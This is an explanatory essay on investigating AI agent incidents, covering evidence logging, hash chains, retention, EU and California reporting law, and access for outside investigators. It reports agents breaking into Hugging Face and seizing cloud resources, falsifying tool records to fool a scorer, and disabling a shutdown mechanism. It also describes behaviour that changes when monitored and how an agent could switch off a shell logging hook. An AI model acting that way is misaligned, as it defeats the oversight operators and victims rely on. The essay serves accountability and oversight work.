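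On this definition, a proposed motive can also be wrong. If concern for human rights alone had driven Kimi K2.5's warnings, the model should have been at least as ready to warn a regulator or a reporter as anyone else. Aditya and Gerson varied the recipient and found that it warned the company's board in 88% of runs, a reporter in 29%, a regulator in 23% and the company's landlords in 11%. The recipient's financial stake explains that pattern better, although the ethical content clearly mattered too. The essay also describes models that disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down while they were solving mathematics problems. This behavior looked like self-preservation, but it disappeared when researchers made clear that the instruction to allow the shutdown had priority over the problems.

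The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) applies similar tests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If an agent deletes important messages less often when told that people are monitoring it, its behaviour is probably sensitive to whether they would notice. The institute found that strategic factors like this influenced unauthorized behaviour about as much as other changes, such as clearer instructions. It concludes that earlier isolated cases were partly genuine misalignment. The finding also suggests that neither confusion nor scheming is likely to fully explain an agent's behaviour.

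The reply works for choosing a repair, but it makes a knowing violation harder to prove. Investigators have to turn "it knew" into predictions about behaviour, such as that the agent will hide what it did or act differently when watched, and an agent that knew may still do neither. When the tests leave the question open, the operator should choose controls that would stop a knowing violation, because they also stop honest mistakes, whereas a clearer prompt may not stop an agent that already understood the rule.

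## What must be recorded and kept

An operator has to decide what to record long before knowing which incidents will need investigating. For example, OpenAI's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to estimate when each one happened. Published proposals cover most of what an investigator needs to reconstruct one run, but they largely leave out the records that would reveal drift, such as a fixed baseline, a sample of ordinary runs and a note of who dismissed which warning.

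### A specification

Each row of the table starts from a question an investigator asks. "Life of the agent" means until the operator has retired the agent and the time limit for legal claims has passed. The other periods are minimums, and the operator should stop all deletion as soon as it suspects an incident.

| Question | Evidence | Who records it | Protection | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
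| What had someone approved at the time? | Dated versions of prompts, policies and permission settings | Operator | Editors can add a version but not overwrite one | Life of the agent |
| Did a person approve this action? | The decision, the approver's authority and a copy of what the screen displayed | Approval software | The agent cannot write to it | One year |
| On whose authority did the agent act? | Each handover between people and agents, with its task, limits and expiry | Scaffold and the service that issues credentials | The sender signs each handover | One year |
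| What did the agent receive and produce? | Full inputs, outputs, reasoning, tool calls and summaries | Scaffold; the model's developer for hidden reasoning | Encryption and a hash chain | One year |
| What happened as a result? | Requests received and changes made | Whoever runs the system acted upon | The agent's operator cannot edit it | One year |
| Which agent acted? | A separate identity for each running agent | Service that issues credentials | No shared accounts | One year |
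| In what order? | A time for every action | Scaffold and the system acted upon | Synchronised clocks that the agent cannot set | One year |
| Would it do the same again? | A copy of the files and memory from which to rerun the agent | Sandbox software | Read-only copy | 30 days |
| Had the software changed? | Versions and settings of the model, scaffold and tools | Developer and operator | Same as for prompts | Life of the agent |
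| Has practice moved? | A fixed baseline | Operator | A second copy outside the team that runs the agent | Life of the agent |
| Is this deviation unusual? | A random sample of ordinary runs | Operator | Software draws the sample and removes personal data | Life of the agent |
| Who knew, and what did they decide? | Each warning, its recipient, the decision and the reason | The person who decides | Corrections are new entries | Life of the agent |

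The copy of the approval screen matters because the person who clicks authorizes only what the prompt disclosed. If the online shop's software saves only "approved, 14:02", an investigator can't tell whether the team leader saw the claim's total or just a payment of $150.

For delegated authority, Surapani and colleagues describe each tool call by its operation, target and arguments, the people and agents whose authority it draws on, and the limits that applied. They trace who passed authority to whom separately from where the text in the agent's input came from. In their example, an email leads an agent to request a payment. The authority traces back to a user who wanted only a summary, while the text that led to the request traces back to a stranger's email. An investigator with only the record of authority would know that the payment was unauthorized, but not what had prompted it.

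*Beyond Predictable Paths* calls for recording the identity behind each tool call, because an agent may work under a user's account or its own. AWS, for instance, gave Kiro the permissions of the engineer using it. If an agent also uses the engineer's credentials, the access log will show the engineer's name whether the engineer or the agent deleted something.

The same paper notes that when an agent operates a web page by clicking on it, the log may record only the region where the click landed, which means little once the page has changed. The paper recommends translating such events into descriptions of the action, such as "clicked the approve button". The translation is an interpretation and may be wrong, so the operator should also keep the original event and an image of the page.

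### Warnings, and people who perform for the log

Suppose that in the second month, a payments clerk tells the manager that the refund agent has split eight claims. "Few cases and the claims look genuine. Review if there are more than ten in a month" would be a better record of the manager's decision than "Closed, no action", because it records what the manager believed and sets a limit that a colleague can check. The agent split 14 claims in the third month, so this note would have led to a review.

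Each entry should also refer to earlier warnings of the same kind. At OpenAI, such a reference could have connected the May and June sightings of the agents' message board. Vaughan could reconstruct how NASA came to accept O-ring damage because its engineers had written down their reasons at each step.

People who expect an investigator to read an entry may write it to protect themselves, or may phone a colleague and write nothing. Extra boxes to tick would probably make this worse. In the children's wards mentioned earlier, two nurses signed for each dose, as the rule required, but they did not reliably do the second check. OpenAI's agents similarly falsified tool records for an automatic scorer that did not exist.

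Where possible, software should record traces that the work leaves anyway. The text on an approval screen and the time it stayed open are better evidence than a tick next to "I have read this". Even those traces lose their value if managers judge staff by them, because people will leave the screen open for longer.

A person's reason for a decision leaves no such trace, so operators depend on people to record it honestly. People are more likely to do so if an entry takes a minute to write and honest mistakes aren't punished. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the EU's rules on reporting aviation incidents, which combine a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of the person reporting.

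### What existing proposals ask for

The table compares the specification with three proposals. The Agent Execution Record comes from *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, a paper by two Oracle employees. "Partly" means that a proposal covers some of the item or only the agent's side of it.

| Item | Ezell and colleagues | *Beyond Predictable Paths* | Agent Execution Record | Follows from research on drift |
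|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated prompts, policies and permissions | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Approvals with what the approver saw | No | Partly | No | – |
| Delegated authority | Partly | Yes | Yes | – |
| Full inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes | Partly | – |
| Effects logged by the system acted upon | Partly | Partly | Partly | – |
| Identity for each agent | Partly | Yes | Partly | – |
| Time of each action | Yes | No | Partly | – |
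| Snapshots for reruns | Partly | Partly | Partly | – |
| Model and scaffold versions | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed baseline | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sample of ordinary runs | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Warnings and decisions | No | No | No | Yes |

Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The report would contain redacted logs, the exact version of the system, and settings such as the random seed. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and other software around the model. It would also keep the state of each tool (the contents of a shopping cart, for example) before, during and after the agent used it.

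*Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on 23 experts, is about attacks on agents, but it suggests that investigators could also use its description of an agent for other incidents. It adds records of every read from and write to the agent's memory, the chain of delegation, and the messages between agents. It also pairs the design with what happened: the autonomy the design allowed and how much the agent exercised, the tools available and those used, and the agents planned and those that took part.

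These pairs are close to work as prescribed and work as done. An investigator could use them to find the kind of drift that Snook described, in which practice changes while the rules stay the same. They would not reveal drift in the rules themselves, such as in Alaska Airlines' greasing intervals, because finding that requires an earlier version of the rules for comparison.

All three proposals are mainly about collecting good evidence on individual runs, so it is understandable that none asks for a fixed baseline. The baseline should contain the procedure as someone first approved it, the rate of each known deviation in the first months, and the agent's dated answers to a fixed set of test questions. An investigator may later want to count something that nobody thought of at the start, which is why the operator also needs complete ordinary runs. If it keeps 300 random runs from each version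 of the agent and none contains a certain deviation, the deviation probably occurs in fewer than 1% of runs, because

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

The Agent Execution Record comes closest to this, because users can "pin" past runs and try new versions of the agent on them. But people choose which runs to pin, and they will probably choose the interesting ones. The small-scale version of the software deletes unpinned runs after 14 days, or once it holds 50 records. An agent that handles hundreds of cases a day, which is the paper's intended use, would reach 50 records within hours. The paper proposes separate database storage for large companies.

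### Checking an agent's account against independent capture

In an Agent Execution Record, the agent notes at each step what it intends to do, what it observes and what it concludes. In the paper's example, an agent investigates why users cannot reach a database. It first confirms that the database's network address is correct, then finds that one of three servers is not accepting connections. It drops its original plan, examines that server and concludes that the server ran out of memory. An engineer can later look up which observation changed the plan without searching through pages of reasoning.

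The agent writes these notes itself, so they are work as disclosed. To check them, the paper proposes three recorders that work without the agent's help:

- A wrapper around each connected tool copies every request and every reply.
- A hook in the command shell, the program that runs typed commands, logs each command before it starts.
- A background program logs every file that the agent creates, changes or deletes.

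The agent can read these logs but cannot write to them. After the session, a separate program compares them with the agent's record, lists the mismatches and calculates a "fidelity score" between 0 and 1.

In one deployment, an agent reported that it had searched the Montreal region, but its request had specified Ashburn. Anyone who read only the agent's report would have believed it. Comparing the report with the request's inputs reveals the error, whatever caused it.

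The paper reports no test results. It describes plans to measure how often the two records disagree and how the score changes with more complicated tasks, but nobody yet knows how many actions the recorders miss. The best evidence for the general approach is still Dai and colleagues' experiment with a log kept outside the scaffold.

An agent could probably disable the hook in the command shell, although the paper says it cannot. The hook relies on a feature of Bash, a common shell, that an ordinary command can switch off, and other shells don't load the hook. The hook would also log that a Python program had started, but not everything the program did. An agent that tried to hide something, as some of OpenAI's did, might therefore succeed. Records kept outside the agent's machine, such as the logs of the system the agent acts on, are harder to avoid.

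The paper lists the components of the fidelity score but gives no formula. If the score is the share of matching calls, one serious mismatch in a long run would hardly lower it, which is also a weakness of the fitness score in conformance checking.

Recorded tool results also allow a limited rerun. Software can give the old results to a new model and compare its conclusions with the original agent's, without touching any live system. This works only while the new model makes the same requests as the original agent, because any other request has no recorded reply. A full rerun, in which the agent can act differently, needs a snapshot of the files and memory.

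### Append-only and hash-chained logs

Append-only storage allows new entries but blocks edits and deletions. It is a sensible first protection, though an administrator can often lift the restriction. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, recommend append-only or tamper-evident storage after finding that they could alter the logs of three of the four agents they tested.

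A hash chain does not prevent changes, but it can reveal them. A hash function turns any text into a short code. In a chained log, the code $c_i$ of each entry $e_i$ also depends on the code before it:

$$c_i = H(c_{i-1}, e_i).$$

We can work through the principle by hand with a much simpler function. The starting code is $c_0 = 1$. Each refund's code is the last three digits of 31 times the previous code plus the refund amount in dollars. The first refund of $150 gives $31 \times 1 + 150 = 181$. The second, also $150, gives $31 \times 181 + 150 = 5761$, so its code is 761.

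| Entry | Original code | Code if someone changes the second refund to $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of $150 | 181 | 181 |
| Refund of $150 | 761 | 661 |
| Refund of $40 | 631 | 531 |

The third entry is the same in both versions, but its code differs because it depends on the second entry. Anyone who knows that the last code should be 631 can therefore tell that something earlier has changed. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which takes in the whole entry. Nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same SHA-256 code.

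An altered log can still look valid. Someone who controls the log can change the second refund and replace the later codes with recalculated ones, 661 and 531. They can also remove the last entry, which leaves a valid chain of two. To prevent this, the operator has to send the latest code and the number of entries to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. If it does this daily, a dishonest employee has at most a day to rewrite an entry unnoticed.

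When the codes don't match, the investigator knows that the log has changed but not what the original entry was, so the operator also needs a second copy of the log. A chain also can't reveal an action that was never logged or an entry that was false from the start.

### How long to keep records, and at what cost

An operator should base the retention period on how long it takes to discover problems. Anthropic found the false tip to the Philadelphia police after 72 days, by which time a 30-day rule would have deleted the transcript. In August 2026, it found a break-in that Claude had carried out in January. A six-month rule could have deleted that transcript by the end of July.

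Gradual change takes even longer to notice. Suppose the shop keeps logs for six months and an investigator arrives at the end of the eighth. The first two months are gone, so the earliest surviving figure is the 14 splits of the third month. Splits seem to have tripled by the sixth month, when there were 44, but they had actually risen elevenfold since the first. One year is a reasonable minimum for keeping full transcripts, but no affordable period is long enough for every kind of drift. The monthly counts take up almost no space, so the shop can keep them for as long as it uses the agent.

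Storage cost is a fairly weak reason not to keep these records, at least for text. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* roughly estimates that an idealised run of ten steps takes up about 560 kilobytes if the software saves the agent's entire state after each step, and 25 to 130 kilobytes as an Agent Execution Record. Even at 560 kilobytes per claim, the shop's 2,000 claims a month would fill only about 13 gigabytes a year.

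Long runs get expensive if the software keeps saving the same text. If every step adds an amount $s$ and the software saves everything so far each time, then $n$ steps take up

$$s(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{s\,n(n+1)}{2},$$

compared with $sn$ if it saves each piece once. For ten steps that is 5.5 times as much, and for 1,800 steps about 900 times. The scaffold should therefore store each piece of text once and refer back to it.

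Snapshots take up the most storage. If each took up two gigabytes, the shop's claims would need four terabytes a month. The specification therefore limits how long snapshots are kept to 30 days, unless someone flags the run or it belongs to the random sample. The operator can also save space by storing only the files that have changed since the previous snapshot.

### Privacy, zero-retention contracts and trade secrets

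A complete log of a support agent's work contains customers' names, addresses, photos and complaints. Data-protection law generally requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it once they no longer need it. An operator can't justify keeping a record just because it might one day be useful.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation becomes necessary. They suggest a longer initial period where harm is more likely or could be more severe, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions or can buy things through a user's account. Under this approach, an operator would keep the refund agent's transcripts longer than those of an agent that only answers questions about opening hours.

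If a hash chain contains the entries themselves, deleting one customer's entry breaks every later link. The operator can avoid this by storing the entries elsewhere and putting only their hashes in the chain, where the hashes remain after the entries are deleted. However, a short entry is easy to guess, and anyone can check a guess by hashing it and comparing the result. The software should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and delete that number along with the entry.

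Some of the data that the proposals would record should not be logged. *Beyond Predictable Paths* includes the authentication tokens an agent used in its list of what to record, and these can work like passwords. An intruder or another agent that could read the log could use any tokens that were still valid. Logging an identifier for each token instead is enough to trace who used it.

Zero-retention contracts, under which the developer stores none of a customer's data by default, are a harder problem. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases, and suggest that strict rules on who qualifies could at least reduce misuse. The customer can still keep its own logs, however. Its scaffold assembles the inputs and carries out the tool calls, so it can record both, and the main thing missing is the model's hidden reasoning. With Codex, the user's machine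 receives that reasoning in encrypted form. A customer could store the encrypted blocks and ask OpenAI to decrypt them after an incident, which would work only if OpenAI still had the key and agreed.

Companies also worry that records will expose trade secrets, such as their prompts and scaffold code. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes an attacker who causes an incident just to make a company reveal confidential information in its report. This risk is a good reason to limit what goes into a report but a weak one for not keeping the evidence, because a company can store its logs privately and give an auditor only the latest hash. The auditor learns nothing about the logs' contents from the hash, and an investigator who later gets access to the logs can use it to check whether the company has altered them since.

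### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act contains general duties to log and to keep logs, but they cover only high-risk systems and do not yet apply. High-risk systems include many systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. An agent that conducts job interviews would normally count as high-risk. The shop's refund agent and most coding agents probably would not.

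The duties are in three articles:

- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime.
- **Article 19** requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, to keep those logs.
- **Article 26(6)** requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to keep them too.

The minimum period is six months in both cases. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, the period must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a provider could not safely rely on the minimum if problems with its system usually take a year to surface. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. The duty covers only logs under the provider's control. If a bank's agent acts on another company's system, the article does not require the agent's provider to keep that company's log.

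The Act is much less specific about what the logs must contain. *Article 12, EU AI Act* sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that the Act prescribes no fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation, and that six months may pass before anyone recognises an attack that builds up in small steps.

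In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. It changed Articles 11, 17, 25 and 27, and postponed the application of Articles 12, 19 and 26 without changing their wording. For the uses listed in the Act, such as employment and credit, National Law Review reports that the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, *Beyond Predictable Paths* gives the new date as 2 August 2028. For machinery, the European Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements, including Article 19, into the EU's machinery rules (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

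Late technical standards were one reason for the amendments. Standards are meant to turn the Act's general duties into requirements that an engineer can follow, and for logging they could supply the missing list of fields. *Beyond Predictable Paths* discusses two international standards documents that bear on agents, though neither is mainly about logs. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers keeping AI systems controllable, and ISO/IEC 42105 covers human oversight.

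The same paper states that Article 73's duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems has applied since 2 August 2026. Until at least December 2027, a provider may therefore have to report an incident for which the Act did not yet require it to keep logs.

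## Who investigates, and with what access

Most of the evidence about an agent incident belongs to the company under investigation. Complete logs are of little use to anyone else if that company decides who may read them. How independent an investigation is depends on who controls five things:

- the scope, meaning the events, dates and questions it covers
- the evidence
- interviews with staff
- publication of the findings
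- the money that pays for the work

An investigator who takes no fee from the company may still depend on it for evidence, seeing only the transcripts that it selects.

### How air accident investigations work

People who want independent investigations of AI incidents often point to aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the international rules for accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Under Annex 13, the country where an accident happened normally has to investigate it. Its investigators must have unrestricted authority over the inquiry and unhampered access to the wreckage, flight recorders and other records. Their sole objective is to prevent further accidents. Courts and regulators can still assign blame, but only in separate proceedings.

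In the United States, the NTSB does this work. Congress funds it, and it can subpoena documents and witnesses. Because it is separate from the regulator, the FAA, its report on the crash of flight 261 could list both the longer maintenance intervals and the FAA's approval of them among the causes.

The NTSB still needs the companies' help, because nobody knows an aircraft as well as the people who build and fly it. Airlines, manufacturers and unions lend specialists, who help establish the facts under the board's direction but don't write the analysis. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The board cannot fine anyone or order a repair, so its influence depends on its published findings and recommendations.

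Annex 13 also protects testimony. A country may release witness statements or cockpit recordings for other purposes only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. In the US, by contrast, the NTSB publishes many interview transcripts, but the law bars anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Lawyers can still use the facts its investigators collected.

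### The arrangements of 2026

The table compares the NTSB with three arrangements that AI companies agreed to in 2026.

| | NTSB | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Transluce at OpenAI, from December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The board decides | Seven agreed questions, for a period OpenAI set | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | OpenAI's tests of its models' alignment |
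| Evidence | The board can demand it | OpenAI selected transcripts and added more on request | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
| Interviews | The board can compel testimony | Staff volunteered answers | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No right to them in the published terms |
| Publication | The board publishes | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | No veto; Anthropic can require cuts in set categories | OpenAI can request cuts; nothing on internal-only models |
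| Payment | Congress | No fee, free computing | No fee, free computing | No fee, free computing |

All three arrangements exist because a company agreed to them, and none gives the investigators a legal right to evidence the company would rather withhold.

### Six days at OpenAI

The two METR employees and one Redwood employee who investigated the Hugging Face break-in agreed on their seven questions on 29 July, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and METR concentrated on the last week. This period excluded the first message board in May and the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's cloud systems on 19 July. The inquiry also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. It covered what the agents did and why, so it didn't explain why staff had let a suspicious run continue on 27 June.

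The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR was free to describe the terms of the work. It states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the cuts METR points out.

Critics thought the inquiry far too narrow because it did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The investigators also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The most basic complaint is that investigators who need an invitation have a reason to be gentle, since OpenAI can decline to invite them again.

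METR acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive conclusions. It argues that voluntary access still produced a great deal. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and invited the investigators back twice, after they had raised questions about the data and reported that it was incomplete. Without that cooperation, the public might never have learned that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

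The defence is a good reason for METR to have accepted the terms, but the problem remains because readers cannot tell which judgement calls METR made differently. Concern about future invitations probably didn't affect the counts of agents and messages, but it could have affected which examples METR chose and how harshly it described them. Companies can also choose which incidents outsiders see. OpenAI could no longer keep this break-in quiet, because Hugging Face had announced it before OpenAI brought anyone in.

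### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before the first visit, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. As The Decoder summarises it, companies should log incidents systematically, and independent researchers should lead the investigations of the most serious ones or at least review them in depth. For this they would need to:

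- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the environments in which the agents worked
- interview staff
- search the training data with classifiers

A classifier here is an AI model that answers a fixed question about each training run, such as whether the agent contacted another agent. It could show how often the behaviour occurred in training and whether the agent was rewarded for it. To test whether those runs caused the behaviour, researchers would have to train a model without them and see what changed. METR calls such experiments helpful for even deeper investigations, but they are expensive because each one repeats some of the training.

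The inquiry at OpenAI covered only part of this list, mainly the transcripts and some questions to staff. METR's proposal also allows for this kind of inquiry. A full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The six days at OpenAI produced a lot as a first inquiry, but the critics are right that it cannot replace a full investigation.

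### Evaluators who stay

A team that already works inside a company doesn't have to negotiate access in the days after an incident. It can also look at earlier stages of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problems behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development and that tests of a finished model could not have caught them.

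In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving an outside team such as METR ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's access had begun. Anthropic may require cuts only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. Under earlier, stricter terms, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed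 an internal report for METR, but it did not ask for any cuts.

In November, METR published its first large assessment from inside Anthropic, on how much AI speeds up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That is nearly 140 working days, compared with 18 at OpenAI. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could cut any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the one it described in October. The work had started in August, which may explain the difference.

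A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about these cuts. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Outside verification matters more for AI than for aircraft. An engineer who reads that a jackscrew's threads had worn away can rely on the established science of how metal wears. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who was one of the investigators at OpenAI but writes here in a personal capacity, thinks that talk of "auditing" is therefore premature, and that evidence about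 risk should be public. Methods for identifying an agent's motives are similarly unsettled, so researchers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

OpenAI's programme is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the uncut findings.

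The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. The research model that did most of the Hugging Face break-in was internal-only, so under Transluce's terms the public could not have read any findings about it.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That makes it difficult for someone like the on-call staff of 27 June to raise a concern in confidence. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen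 the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the voluntary programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise.

Gyges (2026) rejects even Anthropic's arrangement outright in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Writing in September, before the detailed terms were public, Gyges argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

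METR's funding is less of a concern than its access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, and IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. But METR's donors cannot give it access. The October terms stop Anthropic from blocking a report that METR has written, but they don't oblige Anthropic to keep giving METR access for the next one.

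### Learning and liability

If what OpenAI's on-call staff tell investigators could get them fired or help someone sue the company, a lawyer would advise them to say as little as possible. Investigators might then learn too little to prevent the next incident, which could be much worse. This is the best argument for a no-blame inquiry. It is strongest for evidence that exists only in people's memories, because a threat of punishment can lead them to withhold it.

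The best case for liability is that agents can harm people who have no connection with the company that runs them. Suppose a monitoring system costs $1 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $100 million break-in at other firms from 3% to 1%. In millions of dollars, the average loss it prevents each year is

$$(0.03 - 0.01) \times 100 = 2.$$

The system is worth twice what it costs, but a company that never pays for damage to others would save money by leaving it out. Victims also have to prove what happened, and most of the evidence is on the company's servers. If a no-blame inquiry kept that evidence secret, victims could lose their only chance of compensation.

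Aviation combines no-blame investigations with separate ways of holding airlines accountable. Airlines compensate victims, regulators can ground them, and prosecutors can bring charges, so the NTSB can leave blame to others. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers. Companies that run AI agents need no comparable licence, and courts have had little time to decide what they are liable for. If AI investigations copied only the no-blame inquiry, these companies would get the same protection as airlines without the same pressure to operate safely.

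Most bodies that can currently demand evidence do not study causes. METR studies causes but depends on consent. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission can demand OpenAI's documents, but their job is to find violations of the law. Congress can also demand evidence, and it has so far called on METR for expertise. In September, Painter told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

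A reasonable compromise would keep employees' statements to investigators, and the investigators' analysis, out of lawsuits. Courts could still use logs, transcripts and emails that existed before the inquiry. Transcripts need no special protection, because the risk of a lawsuit will not reduce what the agent writes. Employees' protection should have limits. The EU's rules on reporting aviation incidents withdraw protection in cases of wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. Under a similar rule, an employee who misjudged an alert would normally keep the protection, while a manager who knew that agents were breaking into other companies and let them continue would lose it.

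### Whom companies have to tell, and how fast

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) set deadlines for reporting some serious AI incidents to the authorities.

| Law | Event | Whom the company tells | Latest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | 2 days |
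| | Death of a person | The same | 10 days |
| | Any other serious incident | The same | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| | Such an incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems on the EU market. A serious incident is either of the first two events in the table, or any incident that leads to serious harm to health, property or the environment, or to a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It may send an incomplete report first.

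SB 53 covers developers of the largest models, those trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm (the law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage)
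- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The online shop would not have to report its split refunds under either law. Much of the Hugging Face break-in would probably fall outside both laws too. Article 73 would probably not apply, because the agents were taking an internal test and were not a high-risk system on the market. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and this might cover the small part that GPT-5.6 Sol played. Under SB 53, only the last of the four kinds of incident could apply, since nobody died or was injured and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The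 agents falsified records, but METR found that they meant to fool an automatic scorer rather than people, so lawyers could argue about whether that counts as deceiving the developer.

Under both laws, the deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident. Even if the laws had covered Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, the 72 days before Anthropic found it would not have counted toward the deadlines. A company that searches its transcripts may therefore take on duties it could have avoided by never looking. Regulators could reduce the advantage of not looking by requiring regular searches.

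Neither law provides for an independent investigator. SB 53 requires a short description of the incident and exempts the report from public records requests. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate its own system and cooperate with the authorities. The provider must inform them before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the refund agent were a high-risk system and had caused a serious incident, its provider could stop it immediately but would have to notify the authorities before deleting the note that recommended splitting payments.
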